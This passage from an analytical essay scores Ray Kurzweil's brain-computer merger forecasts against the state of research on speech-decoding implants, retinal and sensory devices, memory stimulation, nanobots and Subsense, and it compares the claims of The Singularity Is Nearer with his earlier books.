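| Published | Participant | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Stanford | Woman with ALS | 125,000 | 62 | 24% |
| 2023, San Francisco | Woman after a stroke | About 1,000 in tests | 78 | 25% |
| 2024, Davis | Harrell | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% |
| 2026, Davis, home use | Harrell | 125,000 | 56 | Under 1% in tests |
| 2026, Neuralink | One trial participant, first week | Not given | 75 | 5.8% |

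The 2026 Davis study is the most important, because it followed Harrell at home. Nature Asia reports that he used the system for more than 3,800 hours over almost two years, or over five hours a day, and produced 183,060 sentences. The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* reports that he returned to full-time work as an environmental advocate. Harrell rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct, which was accurate enough for him to rely on the system. It was probably somewhat less accurate in everyday use than in tests, where it got 99% of words right, because at that rate nearly every sentence should have been mostly correct.

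Neuralink's early result is faster but comes from one person over one week. The company aims for 140 words a minute, roughly the pace of conversation. Its speech trial, an early test of safety and feasibility, began in October 2025 and should finish in October 2028, according to registry data in FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256*.

These systems decode the movements of attempted speech, not thoughts in general. Another BrainGate study, published in 2025, came closer to private thought. Four participants imagined saying sentences without trying to move their mouths, and the system decoded at best 74% of the words correctly. The researchers could also block decoding until the participant imagined a password. Imagined speech produced a weaker version of the brain activity pattern for attempted speech, which explains why a movement decoder could detect it. Ideas that a person has not put into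 words would need a different kind of decoder, and perhaps electrodes in many more parts of the brain.

### Approvals in China and the United States

China approved the NEO brain implant on 13 March 2026 for adults up to 60 who have a spinal cord injury in the neck and can't grasp with their fingers. The implant detects when the user is trying to close a hand, and an inflatable glove closes it. Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant* reports 36 operations before approval, 4 in a feasibility study and 32 in a larger trial. Surgeons at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai implanted the first prescribed device four months after approval, according to Fudan University's *World’s First* (2026).

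Grasp improved in all 32 patients in the larger trial, according to Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026). One patient, Dong, eventually wrote his name without the device. Because he had trained for at least six hours a day, it is hard to tell how much of his recovery came from the implant rather than from practice. Paradromics, a competitor, objects in *China's Recent Developments and What They Mean for the U.S* to headlines that presented the approval as China overtaking America. The objection is reasonable, because NEO helps people to grasp, which takes far less information than decoding a sentence.

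A second Chinese implant, from NeuroXess, sits under the dura. It entered fast-track review in July, according to *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026). In October, China also approved a device that sends signals into the brain. *中国初の埋め込み型聴覚神経インターフェース製品が正式承認* (People's Daily, 2026) describes it as an auditory brainstem implant, which stimulates the brainstem directly and can help people whose hearing nerve is missing or damaged.

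The FDA has not approved any permanent implant for controlling a computer. In 2025 it cleared Precision's film for use of up to 30 days. Whether NEO is the first approved BCI anywhere depends on whether a BCI has to let its user control something. NeuroPace's epilepsy implant, which the FDA approved in 2013, doesn't do that, but it monitors brain activity for the start of a seizure and stimulates the brain to stop it.

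### Writing to the brain

The best recent results in sending information into the nervous system come from a retinal implant called PRIMA, which was in early trials when Kurzweil's 2019 forecasts fell due. It is a chip two millimetres wide with 378 light-sensitive pixels, which surgeons place under the retina of people who have lost their central vision to macular degeneration. A camera in a pair of glasses projects an infrared image onto the chip, which stimulates the surviving retinal cells. In a trial with results published in 2025, 38 people received the implant and 32 completed a year of follow-up. Of those 32, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart, and most used the device at home to read letters or words. They saw in black and white over a small area, and they read slowly.

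Stimulating the visual cortex could help people whose eyes or optic nerves no longer work, but it is much less advanced. In 2021 a Spanish-led team reported on a blind woman who had about 100 electrodes in her visual cortex for six months. Stimulating one point made her see a spot of light, and stimulating several at once let her identify some letters and the edges of objects. Neuralink plans a similar device with more electrodes and has tested an implant in a blind cat. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists the human trial as upcoming.

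Artificial touch has had clearer practical benefits. At the University of Pittsburgh, a paralysed man controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex while other electrodes stimulated the brain area that senses his hand. When the arm touched an object, he felt it in his own fingers. The feedback cut his median time for picking up and moving objects from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. A team in Switzerland sent the brain's commands to the spinal cord instead of to a machine. With two linked implants, one man with a partial spinal injury could stand, walk and climb stairs.

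All these devices produce sensations or trigger movements by stimulating parts of the nervous system whose layout scientists know well. Neighbouring points on the skin, for example, have neighbouring points in the touch area of the brain. No comparable layout is known for facts or arguments, and nobody has put a sentence's meaning into a person's brain by stimulating it. The lack of brain models matters most for writing ideas into the brain, because engineers would have to know which neurons to stimulate, whereas a decoder can learn from examples of what a person was trying to do. An electrode also activates many neurons at once.

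### The implants that already existed

Kurzweil's defenders can point out that neural implants are far more common than the BCI trials suggest. A cochlear implant splits sound into frequency bands and sends each band to a different electrode in the inner ear. With at most about two dozen electrodes, it lets many deaf people follow a conversation. The hearing researcher Fan-Gang Zeng estimated that the worldwide total of these implants reached a million in 2022. Deep brain stimulators send steady pulses to a small region deep in the brain. About 160,000 people had received one by 2019, according to a review by the neurosurgeon Andres Lozano and colleagues.

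These successes are good evidence that people will accept a device in the head if it helps them enough, and that electronics can work there for decades. They are weaker evidence for Kurzweil's foresight, because the FDA had approved a cochlear implant for adults in 1984 and deep brain stimulation for tremor in 1997, both before *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Doctors have since extended both to more patients, but still to treat illness or disability. A deep brain stimulator is also a poor model for the merger, because its repeated pulses change how a brain circuit behaves without giving the person any information.

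Kurzweil's one forecast about ordinary hearing implants, that they would be "widely used" by 2019, was partly met. "Widely used" here means that a good share of the people the implants could help use them. Most deaf children in some rich countries get an implant, but common estimates for eligible adults are below 10%, and access is much worse in poor countries.

### Can an implant improve a healthy mind?

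The evidence on memory comes almost entirely from people with epilepsy whose doctors had already put electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues tested what they called a memory prosthesis. They recorded from each patient's hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, during a task in which the patient saw an image and later had to pick it out from several. They then modeled the pattern of activity that led to that patient's correct answers. Stimulating the hippocampus with that pattern improved performance by about 35%.

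Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues used a simpler method in 25 patients the same year. Their software detected brain activity that usually preceded forgetting and only then stimulated the temporal cortex, on the side of the brain. Patients recalled about 15% more words. The timing and location of stimulation seem to matter a great deal. In an earlier study of 49 patients, stimulating the hippocampus and a neighbouring region made memory worse.

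Neither method adds memory in Kurzweil's sense, because the patient's own brain still stores all the memories. Many people with epilepsy have poor memories, so the gains may reflect partial repair. Attempts to treat more serious memory loss have been disappointing. A trial of deep brain stimulation in 42 people with mild Alzheimer's disease found no overall benefit after a year.

The study most relevant to reasoning, from 2023, involved five people with lasting problems from brain injuries. Stimulating the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, made them about 32% faster at a test that involved connecting numbers and letters in alternating order. The test measures attention and mental flexibility more than reasoning, and again the stimulation partly restored abilities the participants had lost.

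Very few healthy people have received neural implants. In 2002, the engineer Kevin Warwick had 100 electrodes placed in a nerve in his arm and used them to control a robotic hand. In 2014, the neurologist Phil Kennedy, a pioneer of BCIs, paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes in his brain. He temporarily lost the ability to speak and later had the implant removed. Both men wanted to collect data, and the implants did not improve their mental abilities.

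A healthy person would also gain little from today's implants that read brain signals. Communicating at 56 words a minute transformed Harrell's life, but most people speak more than twice as fast. Neuralink's best cursor score is only slightly above what people achieve with a mouse, and its implant requires brain surgery.

### Scoring the implant forecasts

The forecast that most people would have neural implants in the 2020s will almost certainly prove wrong, although the decade has not ended. There are fewer than two million cochlear implants and deep brain stimulators combined. Even if spinal cord stimulators and every other type brought the total to ten million, that would be about one for every 800 people. To reach half the world's population by the end of the decade, surgeons would have to implant devices in more than 1.3 billion people a year, over four times the number of operations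 of all kinds performed worldwide in 2012.

Kurzweil himself made a more modest claim, that implants in the 2020s would not be just for people with disabilities. This forecast is also not yet due, but the evidence is against it. The BCI companies are recruiting people with paralysis, speech loss or blindness, and Neuralink's first pivotal trial is for ALS. The forecast will be wrong unless a company starts selling an implant to healthy people within three years.

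His forecast that implants for memory and reasoning would be "becoming available" by 2029 is also still open. A product for patients with memory loss would fulfill part of the forecast. Hampson's and Ezzyat's epilepsy studies, both published in 2018, make such a product conceivable, but no memory implant is on sale eight years later. An implant that improves memory or reasoning in healthy people looks much further off.

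Kurzweil also forecast "perfected" high-bandwidth connections by 2029, but the technology is not close to that. Implants can read brain signals well enough for daily use, though at a rate far below what a link to the cloud would need. Writing to the brain is still limited to sensory input and simple stimulation. Neuralink's threads and Synchron's lead still have faults, although these are ordinary engineering problems that the companies may well fix.

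## Nanobots in the bloodstream

Surgeons could hardly operate on billions of healthy people, so Kurzweil's merger needs a way into the brain without surgery, and he proposes nanobots. By December 2026, engineers had built devices that together could do most of what a nanobot would have to do, but each did only part of it, and most were far too big for a capillary. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has come closest, by injecting light-powered electronics, each smaller than a cell, into the blood of mice. Some of these devices settled in the brain and stimulated neurons there.

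### What a nanobot has to do

In 2005 Kurzweil expected nanobots to destroy pathogens, remove debris and correct errors in DNA. Nanobots in the brain would also let people communicate from brain to brain. In a talk reported in MIT Sloan's *With nanotech, expanding the brain to the cloud*, he envisioned nanorobots strengthening the immune system and linking the brain to the cloud by 2030.

Capillaries are a sensible place for such robots because almost every neuron in the brain lies within about 20 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) of a capillary, close enough for an electrode to pick up its spikes. But a brain capillary is only about 5 to 8 µm wide, and red blood cells pass through it in single file. A robot the size of a red cell would block the cells behind it if it stopped to record a neuron. To avoid this, a robot would have to be much thinner than a red cell or leave the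 capillary.

Nanobots would also have difficulty getting from the bloodstream into the brain. The cells that line the brain's capillaries fit tightly together and form the blood-brain barrier, which keeps out most large molecules and particles, though some immune cells can get through.

Wherever it settled, the robot would need power. A battery small enough to fit inside it would store very little energy, so the robot would have to draw power from blood sugar, or from light, ultrasound or a magnetic field supplied from outside the head. It would have to record neurons' activity, stimulate them, and exchange data with a receiver that could tell it apart from billions of other robots. It would also have to leave the body safely or stay for decades without doing harm.

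### Freitas's artificial red blood cell

Kurzweil's favourite example is the respirocyte, an artificial red blood cell that the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas designed on paper in 1998. It would be a sphere 1 µm across, with a wall of diamond-like carbon strong enough to hold oxygen at 1,000 times atmospheric pressure. Molecular rotors in the wall would load oxygen in the lungs and release it in the tissues, and would carry carbon dioxide the other way. Glucose in the blood would power the device. Sensors would measure the surrounding gases, a small computer would control the rotors, and a doctor could send commands by ultrasound. Freitas calculated that respirocytes would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of red cells.

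Kurzweil wrote that a person who replaced 10% of their red cells with respirocytes could sit at the bottom of a pool for four hours. By Freitas's figures, that would take nearly a thousand trillion respirocytes, with a total volume of about half a litre. That is closer to a fifth of a person's red cell volume than a tenth, but the difference doesn't invalidate the idea.

The main difficulty is building even one respirocyte. Each would contain about 18 billion atoms, most of them in exact positions, and nobody knows how to put them there. A respirocyte would also have no contact with neurons, so the design belongs to the medical half of Kurzweil's forecast and has little bearing on the merger.

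### The dispute between Drexler and Smalley

Freitas assumed that engineers would one day have the molecular manufacturing that K. Eric Drexler proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler, an engineer, imagined "assemblers", machines that would build objects by precisely positioning reactive molecules to control where bonds formed.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that an assembler could not build things atom by atom. A chemical reaction involves many atoms around the one being moved, so the assembler would need many fingers to control them all. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would be sticky as well, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

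In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Drexler replied that his assemblers had no such fingers. Ribosomes, which build the body's proteins, also join molecules in a specified order without fingers. Smalley accepted the example but thought it supported his own argument. He wrote that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and that the chemistry of living things can't make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his machines would work without a liquid, holding each molecule until it reacted. Smalley did not believe that pushing molecules together would make them react as intended.

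Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed, but Smalley was right that nobody had demonstrated the chemistry. Kurzweil sided with Drexler in his 2005 book. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems could do, and it called for experiments.

Experimental progress has been slow. Researchers can move single atoms with the tip of a scanning microscope. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a molecule that travels along a track, picks up three amino acids and joins them in order, but it works in a liquid and takes many hours. Neither method is close to being able to manufacture respirocytes.

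However, the merger may not need an assembler. The existing devices closest to nanobots were made with chip-making equipment, ordinary chemistry and living cells. So even if Smalley was right about assemblers, electronics in the bloodstream could still be possible.

### Carriers and steered robots

The smallest candidates are made of DNA. In DNA origami, chemists mix one long strand with many short ones that fold it into a chosen shape. Shawn Douglas, Ido Bachelet and George Church used this method in 2012 to build a barrel about 45 nanometres long with two molecular locks. The barrel opened and exposed its cargo only when both locks bound the right proteins on a cell's surface. The team tested it on cells in a dish.

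In 2018 Suping Li and colleagues injected a similar carrier, a tube about 90 nanometres long, into mice with tumours. A protein in the tumours' blood vessels opened the tube and exposed an enzyme that makes blood clot. The clots cut off the tumours' blood supply and slowed their growth, and the team saw no harmful clotting elsewhere in the mice or in healthy miniature pigs. These carriers fit through any capillary and respond to their surroundings, but they drift with the blood, open only once and send no signal back.

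Magnets offer more control. *Clinically Ready Magnetic Microrobots for Targeted Therapies* (Landers, Hertle et al., 2025) describes a gelatin capsule that contains a drug, iron oxide for steering, and tantalum for visibility on X-rays. A catheter releases the capsule near its target, and electromagnets on either side of the head guide it from there. A rapidly alternating magnetic field then heats the iron oxide, and the capsule dissolves within 40 seconds. In a model of a forking blood vessel, the capsule took the correct branch in more than 95% of tests, with the liquid flowing at up to 84 centimetres a second. The team also steered capsules in living pigs and sheep.

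The capsule is 1.69 millimetres across, more than 200 times the width of a red blood cell, and it would be very hard to shrink. A magnet's pull on a particle depends on how much magnetic material the particle contains. A capsule one tenth as wide would hold a thousandth as much, but the drag of the surrounding liquid would fall only about tenfold. The review *Magnetic microrobots for precision medicine* notes that blood often flows much faster than the smallest robots can swim.

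Some teams get around this by keeping robots near the vessel wall, where blood moves slowly. In *Ultrasound trapping and navigation of microrobots in the mouse brain vasculature* (2023), Del Campo Fonseca, Glück and colleagues used ultrasound to gather tiny bubbles into clusters in the brains of living mice. The clusters moved upstream at only 1.5 micrometres a second, against blood flowing at about 10 millimetres a second.

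Two results from 2026 extend this work:

- A team led by Simone Schürle at ETH Zurich made bullet-shaped particles that tumble in a rotating magnetic field and stir a clot-dissolving drug towards a blockage. Live Science's *Tiny robots can tumble through blood vessels to help dissolve blood clots* reports that the drug worked about ten times faster with the particles in a model vessel. In pigs with clots in the kidney, the combination restored blood flow to a much larger area than the drug alone.
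- At the University of Twente, researchers drove a magnetic screw through sheep brain tissue in the laboratory. They want it to travel through the blood, drill through an artery wall and continue into the brain. IO+'s *World-first* (2026) gives its drilling speed as 0.2 millimetres a second. When the team pumped blood through the tissue's vessels, the fastest rotation the screw could sustain fell from about 1.8 turns a second to less than 0.45.

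No human trial of a steered or self-propelled robot in the bloodstream appears to have begun. According to *Magnetic nanorobots in oncology*, another review, research inside living bodies has been limited to animals, and Schürle's team still has to do longer safety studies before it can test its particles in patients. Doctors do steer swallowed camera capsules around the stomach with magnets, but those are the size of a large pill and don't travel through flowing blood.

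### A robot with its own computer

Magnetic robots have no computer or power supply on board, so they are controlled entirely from outside. *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* (Lassiter, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot measuring 210 by 340 by 50 µm that carries both. Solar cells power a processor, a temperature sensor and four electrodes. The electrodes pass a current through the surrounding liquid, which moves charged particles. These particles drag the liquid along, and the flow carries the robot.

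The researchers program the robot with flashes of light. Each message starts with a passcode that makes the robot store what follows, and different passcodes let the researchers program different groups of robots. The robot then runs on its own. In one experiment, it rotated in place while the liquid around it was warm, and when the liquid cooled, it moved in an arc until it reached a warmer place. In another, it measured the temperature and encoded the reading in its movements, which the team decoded through a microscope.

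The robot is a substantial advance, with about a ten-thousandth of the volume of the previous smallest programmable robot. Penn Engineering's *Penn and Michigan Create World’s Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025) puts the cost at a penny each, but that is an estimate for mass production. The ones in the study cost up to a dollar.

The robot is still about 40,000 times the volume of a red blood cell, so it would need to shrink by an even larger factor than it did last time. Its memory holds roughly 500 bits. It swims at 3 to 5 µm a second, while blood in a capillary moves more than a hundred times faster. The team tested it in dishes of water with a little hydrogen peroxide, a liquid that conducts electricity poorly. The robot slows down as the liquid conducts better, and blood conducts very well, so the same current would barely move it there. Lassiter and colleagues think better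 circuits could make the robot ten times faster and give it nearly 100 times the memory. They don't propose putting this version into anyone's blood. They suggest keeping the robots in a separate layer of liquid above living tissue to measure its temperature.

### Electronics carried by immune cells

The MIT team avoided the problem of propulsion by using living cells to carry its devices. *A nonsurgical brain implant enabled through a cell–electronics hybrid for focal neuromodulation* (Yadav, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes disc-shaped solar cells 10 µm across and about 0.2 µm thick. The team chemically bonded them to monocytes, immune cells that move towards inflammation and can cross the blood-brain barrier.

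The team inflamed a target area in each mouse's brain by injecting a bacterial toxin into the thalamus, deep in the brain. They then injected about two million hybrids into the blood. Three days later, about 14,000 discs, or 0.7% of the total, were in the brain. Discs injected without monocytes did not arrive in measurable numbers, and neither did hybrids in mice whose brains were not inflamed.

To test stimulation, the researchers shone near-infrared light on the heads of four mice for 20 minutes and then counted neurons containing c-Fos, a protein that neurons make after being active. They found about 318 of these neurons per square millimetre in the target area, compared with 73 to 108 in mice that lacked the discs, the light or both. The extra activity faded within a few tens of micrometres of the target's edge. In a separate experiment with electrodes, 14 of 64 recorded neurons fired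 more when the light came on.

This is the most important experiment so far for the merger Kurzweil forecasts. It shows that electronics can reach the brain through the blood, collect power through a mouse's skull and make neurons fire, without surgery to implant them. The only surgery was to create the inflammation. The mice behaved normally, and the team found no damage to their organs.

The hybrids do much less than Kurzweil's nanobots would. The monocyte navigates, and the electronic part is only a solar cell, which can't record, compute or send a message. Two versions respond to different colours of light, so the researchers can control two groups separately, but they can't choose a single neuron. Healthy people also lack the inflammation that attracts the monocytes. MIT News' *New therapeutic brain implants could defy the need for surgery* reports that the team hopes to engineer other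 cells to seek out other parts of the brain, and to add sensing later.

Removing the devices is another open question. Most of the injected hybrids cleared from the body within ten days, but when the researchers put bare discs directly into the brain, the number of discs had not fallen after six months. They saw no toxic effects, and permanence may suit a patient who needs lifelong treatment. But a healthy person who wanted to upgrade or remove the discs would have no way to do so.

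The researchers hope to begin clinical trials by late 2028 through a startup, Cahira Technologies. In July 2026 the NIH Common Fund, a US government programme that supports medical research, said the devices' safety and effectiveness in humans had yet to be determined.

### Subsense and the route through the nose

On 2 September 2026, Subsense, a four-year-old Palo Alto company developing a competing approach, announced that Kurzweil was joining as a product and vision adviser. The company wants people to inhale nanoparticles through the nose, as they would an allergy spray. A cap containing magnetic coils would then control the particles in the brain. Kurzweil told an audience that the ultimate aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). He said that separate devices such as phones slow people's access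 to AI.

The nose is an attractive route because nerves run from its lining directly into the brain, so some substances can bypass the blood-brain barrier. But in animal studies of nasal drugs, usually less than 1% of the dose reaches the brain. Subsense's particles would also have to spread to the right regions once they arrived.

The system would use two kinds of particle, one to read neurons with light and one to stimulate them with magnetic fields, according to Santa Cruz Works' *Subsense and the Quest to Read the Brain Without Surgery*. Eagleman, a neuroscientist who interviewed the company for his podcast, lists papers on both methods as background. Some concern magnetoelectric nanoparticles, which typically have a core that changes shape slightly in a magnetic field and a shell that produces a voltage when the core squeezes or stretches it. Researchers have tried such particles in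 mice with Parkinson's-like symptoms. Another paper proposes particles that scatter light differently when a nearby neuron fires.

Reading brain activity looks much harder than stimulating it. A magnetic field passes through the skull almost unchanged, but light scatters in bone and brain tissue, so the receiver would have to pick out tiny changes from many particles at once.

Subsense is at an early stage. It had raised $17 million by September 2025, according to Neurotech Reports' *Subsense Looks to Nanoparticles as Unique BCI Approach* (2025), and $27 million a year later. It has done some experiments on mice. The cap it showed at the September event was a non-working mock-up. The company is aiming to start its first clinical pilots between 2027 and 2029, according to The Rundown's *Ray Kurzweil joins Subsense’s push for a brain interface*. After that it hopes to sell a medical product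 and eventually a consumer one.

Kurzweil's appointment shows what he considers promising, but it isn't independent evidence that the method will work. It also suggests a more modest design than the one he forecast. Nearly all of Subsense's machinery would be in the cap, and the particles would not swim, navigate, compute or need the bloodstream. If the particles worked, they could still connect a brain to the cloud, so Kurzweil's forecast might be met in a different way under the rules used here.

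### Which functions exist together

The table also includes one device that can record neural activity. In 2025, Sunwoo Lee, Alyosha Molnar and colleagues reported an implant about 300 µm long and 70 µm wide that recorded from neurons in awake mice for a year. Light powers the implant, which sends data as infrared pulses. The researchers had to place it in the brain by hand.

| Requirement | Closest demonstration | Tested in | What is missing |
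|---|---|---|---|
| Travel through brain capillaries | MIT hybrids | Mice | Only 0.7% reached the brain |
| Cross the blood-brain barrier | MIT hybrids | Mice | A way into a brain without inflammation |
| Steer to a chosen place | ETH capsule | Pigs and sheep | A version small enough for capillaries |
| Draw power | MIT hybrids, from near-infrared light | Mice | Enough light through a much thicker human head |
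| Record neurons | Lee and Molnar's implant | Mice | Delivery without surgery |
| Stimulate neurons | MIT hybrids | Mice | Control of individual neurons |
| Compute | Penn and Michigan robot | Dishes | A 40,000-fold reduction in volume |
| Send data out | Lee and Molnar's implant | Mice | A way to tell billions of devices apart |
| Leave safely | ETH Zurich's tumbling particles, which break down within weeks | Mice | The same for electronics in the brain |

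The MIT hybrids combine travel, crossing the blood-brain barrier, power and stimulation. Lee and Molnar's implant combines power, recording and communication, and the Penn and Michigan robot combines power, movement and computing. No device that reached the brain through the blood has recorded a neuron's activity there and transmitted the data. Combining these functions is difficult because each needs space and power, and a device that fits in a capillary has very little of either.

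### Scoring the nanobot forecasts

One of these forecasts has already proved too early. Kurzweil expected that by 2019 microscopic machines that move themselves would be "beginning to be applied to commercial applications", and that they would contain substantial computers. The first robot of that kind small enough to be hard to see appeared in 2025, in a laboratory dish, and nobody sells it for industrial work.

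Kurzweil forecast that nanotechnology "will achieve maturity in the 2020s". Some nanotechnology is already mature by any ordinary standard. Chip factories make parts a few nanometres thick, and billions of people have received vaccines that carry their active ingredient in fatty nanoparticles. But Kurzweil expected cheap table-top machines that would make almost any product by rearranging matter at the molecular level, and he called nanobots the "killer app". Neither exists, and the three years left are very little time to develop both, so this forecast will probably miss.

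Kurzweil's 1999 forecast that nanobot technology would be feasible by 2030 has a better chance of coming true, because one working example would be enough. The MIT hybrids are already the right size and work inside a living animal. If the team adds a sensor and a simple circuit by the end of 2030, the result could count as a nanobot under a loose definition. A stricter definition would exclude it because the monocyte would still do work that the robot should do itself.

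Kurzweil's forecast for the 2030s, in which nanobots connect the neocortex to the cloud, would require a very large number of devices, which is a serious obstacle in itself. At the MIT team's success rate, putting a billion devices into a human brain would mean injecting about 140 billion hybrids, dozens of times the number of monocytes in a person's blood. Heat is another obstacle. The Penn and Michigan robot runs on about 100 billionths of a watt, but a billion devices using that much each would draw 100 watts, about five times what the brain uses. They would have to work in turns or use much less power.

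Engineers would also have to show that the devices can record as well as stimulate, and then that they are safe enough for healthy people. *We Are the Borg*, The American Scholar's review of the 2024 book, questions Kurzweil's description of billions of injected robots as "noninvasive". Regulators would probably question it too, since surgeons couldn't retrieve a billion loose particles the way they can remove a faulty implant. If the first human trial begins in 2028, as the MIT team hopes, Kurzweil's timetable leaves eleven years to get from a few patients with brain disease to people who think partly in the cloud. Surgical implants for controlling a computer have spent more than 20 years in human trials without US approval for permanent use.

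## How The Singularity Is Nearer restated the merger thesis in 2024

Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Nearer* in June 2024, when many millions of people were using language models and one person had a Neuralink implant. He kept his two best-known dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. But he now defined the Singularity as the merger, and he moved several of the steps leading to it from the 2020s to the 2030s. The delay from the publisher's original 2021 release date helped him, because the language models that became his best new evidence were not yet in wide use in 2021.

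### The book's argument

Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each of which processes information in a new way. Atoms and chemistry came first, followed by DNA, brains and human technology. The merger comes in the fifth epoch, when people join their brains to computers, and in the sixth their intelligence spreads through the universe. He places humanity in the fourth epoch now and expects the fifth to begin in 2029, when a machine passes a strict Turing test.

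The Singularity Is Nearer predicts that superhuman AI will then help engineers design much better brain-computer interfaces. In the 2030s, these interfaces will connect the upper layers of the neocortex to "virtual neurons" simulated on computers in the cloud. Nanobots will enter the brain through the blood and install the electrodes for this connection, according to Sam Kean's review in The American Scholar. The book predicts that by 2045 the virtual neurons will have multiplied people's intelligence millions of times.

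Kurzweil wants extra layers because, in his theory of the neocortex, higher levels recognise more abstract patterns, and a data centre has room for many more levels than a skull. The Cato Institute's 2025 review quotes his prediction of "even more abstract thought than our organic brains can currently support". He also expects people to think faster, since neurons work at a few hundred cycles a second and computer chips at several billion.

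Kurzweil writes that when people first connect their brains to computers, the artificial part of their minds will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. By his own figures, that much computing already exists. He credits a 2023 Google Cloud system with 2.6 × 10^19 operations per second, 260,000 times his current estimate for a human brain. People can rent such a system, but they can't use it as part of their own minds.

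### What he kept and what he changed

In 2005 Kurzweil described an "intimate merger" between people and their technology. Asked whether that was the Singularity, he answered, "No, that's just the precursor." The Singularity would come when machines had redesigned themselves so many times that unenhanced people could no longer follow technical progress. *The Singularity Is Nearer* describes people merging with AI and expanding their intelligence with virtual neurons, and Kurzweil then writes, "This event is what I mean by the Singularity."

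The two passages make the change look sharper than it was. In a blog post for The Times of Israel, Daniel Smith quotes another definition from the 2005 book, in which human intelligence expands "by a factor of trillions through merger with its nonbiological form". And in 2024 Kurzweil still expects a transformation too large for people to comprehend in advance. The merger was already part of the idea in 2005, but it has gone from a step towards the Singularity to its central feature. This also separates him from many other futurists, who, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), use "Singularity" for the moment when AI can improve itself without help.

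The new definition makes the forecast harder to fulfil. According to the 2005 question-and-answer page, AI could bring about the Singularity alone by improving itself faster than people could follow. The 2024 definition requires people's brains to be connected to AI, so AI can't bring about the Singularity alone, however capable it becomes. Progress in language models is therefore direct evidence for the older forecast but only indirect evidence for the newer one.

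The table compares the two versions. The entry on implants uses Kurzweil's 1999 essay, because the 2005 question-and-answer page gives no date for them.

| Subject | Earlier forecast | 2024 forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | End of the 2020s | 2029 | None |
| The Singularity | 2045 | 2045 | None |
| Doubling time for price-performance | About a year | About sixteen months | Slower |
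| Scale in 2045 | The machine intelligence created that year is a billion times all human intelligence | People extend their minds "many millions-fold" | Smaller, and about people instead of machines |
| Thinking becomes mostly nonbiological | "As we get to the 2030s" | "By the late 2030s" | Some years later |
| Nanotechnology | Mature in the 2020s | "Maturing" in the 2030s | About a decade later |
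| Brain models | Effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s | Two more decades of research on how detailed a copy must be | Later, and a different question |
| Implants for people without disabilities | The 2020s | Simple brain-computer interfaces affect daily life by about 2034 | Later |

*The Singularity Is Nearer* still bases its argument on the law of accelerating returns, but with a longer doubling time. Its forecast for 2045 is also more modest than the one in *The Singularity Is Near*, though the two measure different things. The 2005 book predicted that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing, while the 2024 book predicts a millionfold expansion of human intelligence. If everyone's intelligence grew that much, the total would be a million times today's.

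The change in Kurzweil's nanotechnology forecast matters most for the merger, because the nanobots depend on that technology. Nautilus reports that he now expects people to master placing single atoms around the 2030s and to have medical nanobots within a decade.

The New Republic quotes Kurzweil as writing that finding out how closely a copy has to imitate a brain will be "one of the major research projects of the next two decades". He is discussing how to reproduce a conscious mind, which is harder than modelling how each region works. But he had forecast effective models of every brain region for about now, and researchers who had them would already know much of the answer.

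In the introduction, Kurzweil gives new dates for nanotechnology and brain interfaces without mentioning the old ones. He does not say in these opening pages that he had expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s. He does recall, in the first chapter, that he had expected AI to reach a great variety of intellectual achievements by 2020, on the way to passing the Turing test by 2029, and he cites *Jeopardy!*, Go, radiology and drug discovery as proof that it did.

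### "We have kept on schedule"

Kurzweil ends his opening survey of the evidence with the sentence "So we have kept on schedule for the Singularity." Most of that evidence concerns computing and AI. He cites the increase in computing power per dollar, the spread of smartphones and social media, and AI that can write essays, pass bar exams and diagnose cancer. He emphasizes GPT-4 and Gemini because they turn ordinary language into computer code, which lowers the barrier between people and machines. His examples from biology are the cost of reading a human genome and medical discoveries made with neural networks.

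AI progress is by far Kurzweil's strongest evidence, since it matches or exceeds what he forecast. His computing figure is weaker evidence, because price-performance doubled more slowly than he forecast.

The genome figure holds up better. A fall of 99.997% means the price halved about fifteen times in less than twenty years, which is close to Kurzweil's yearly rate. But the fall was uneven, and most of it came in the few years after 2007, when laboratories switched to a new kind of sequencing machine. The fall also has little to do with the merger, because cheap DNA sequencing doesn't help a device exchange signals with neurons.

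Brain-computer interfaces get one sentence in this survey: "We're even gaining the ability to finally connect computers to brains directly." The word "finally" is odd, since BrainGate's first participant received his implant in 2004, the year before *The Singularity Is Near* came out. Kurzweil also doesn't say how many electrodes the newer devices have, how many people use them or how much information they carry. He graphs the price of computing over 84 years, but a similar graph for connections to the brain would have tested much better whether the merger is on schedule.

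Kean reports that later in the book Kurzweil calls existing neural implants impressive and says that some can partly replace the hippocampus. He is probably referring to the memory prosthesis that Hampson's team tested. If so, "replace" is too strong, because the patient's own hippocampus still had to store the memories.

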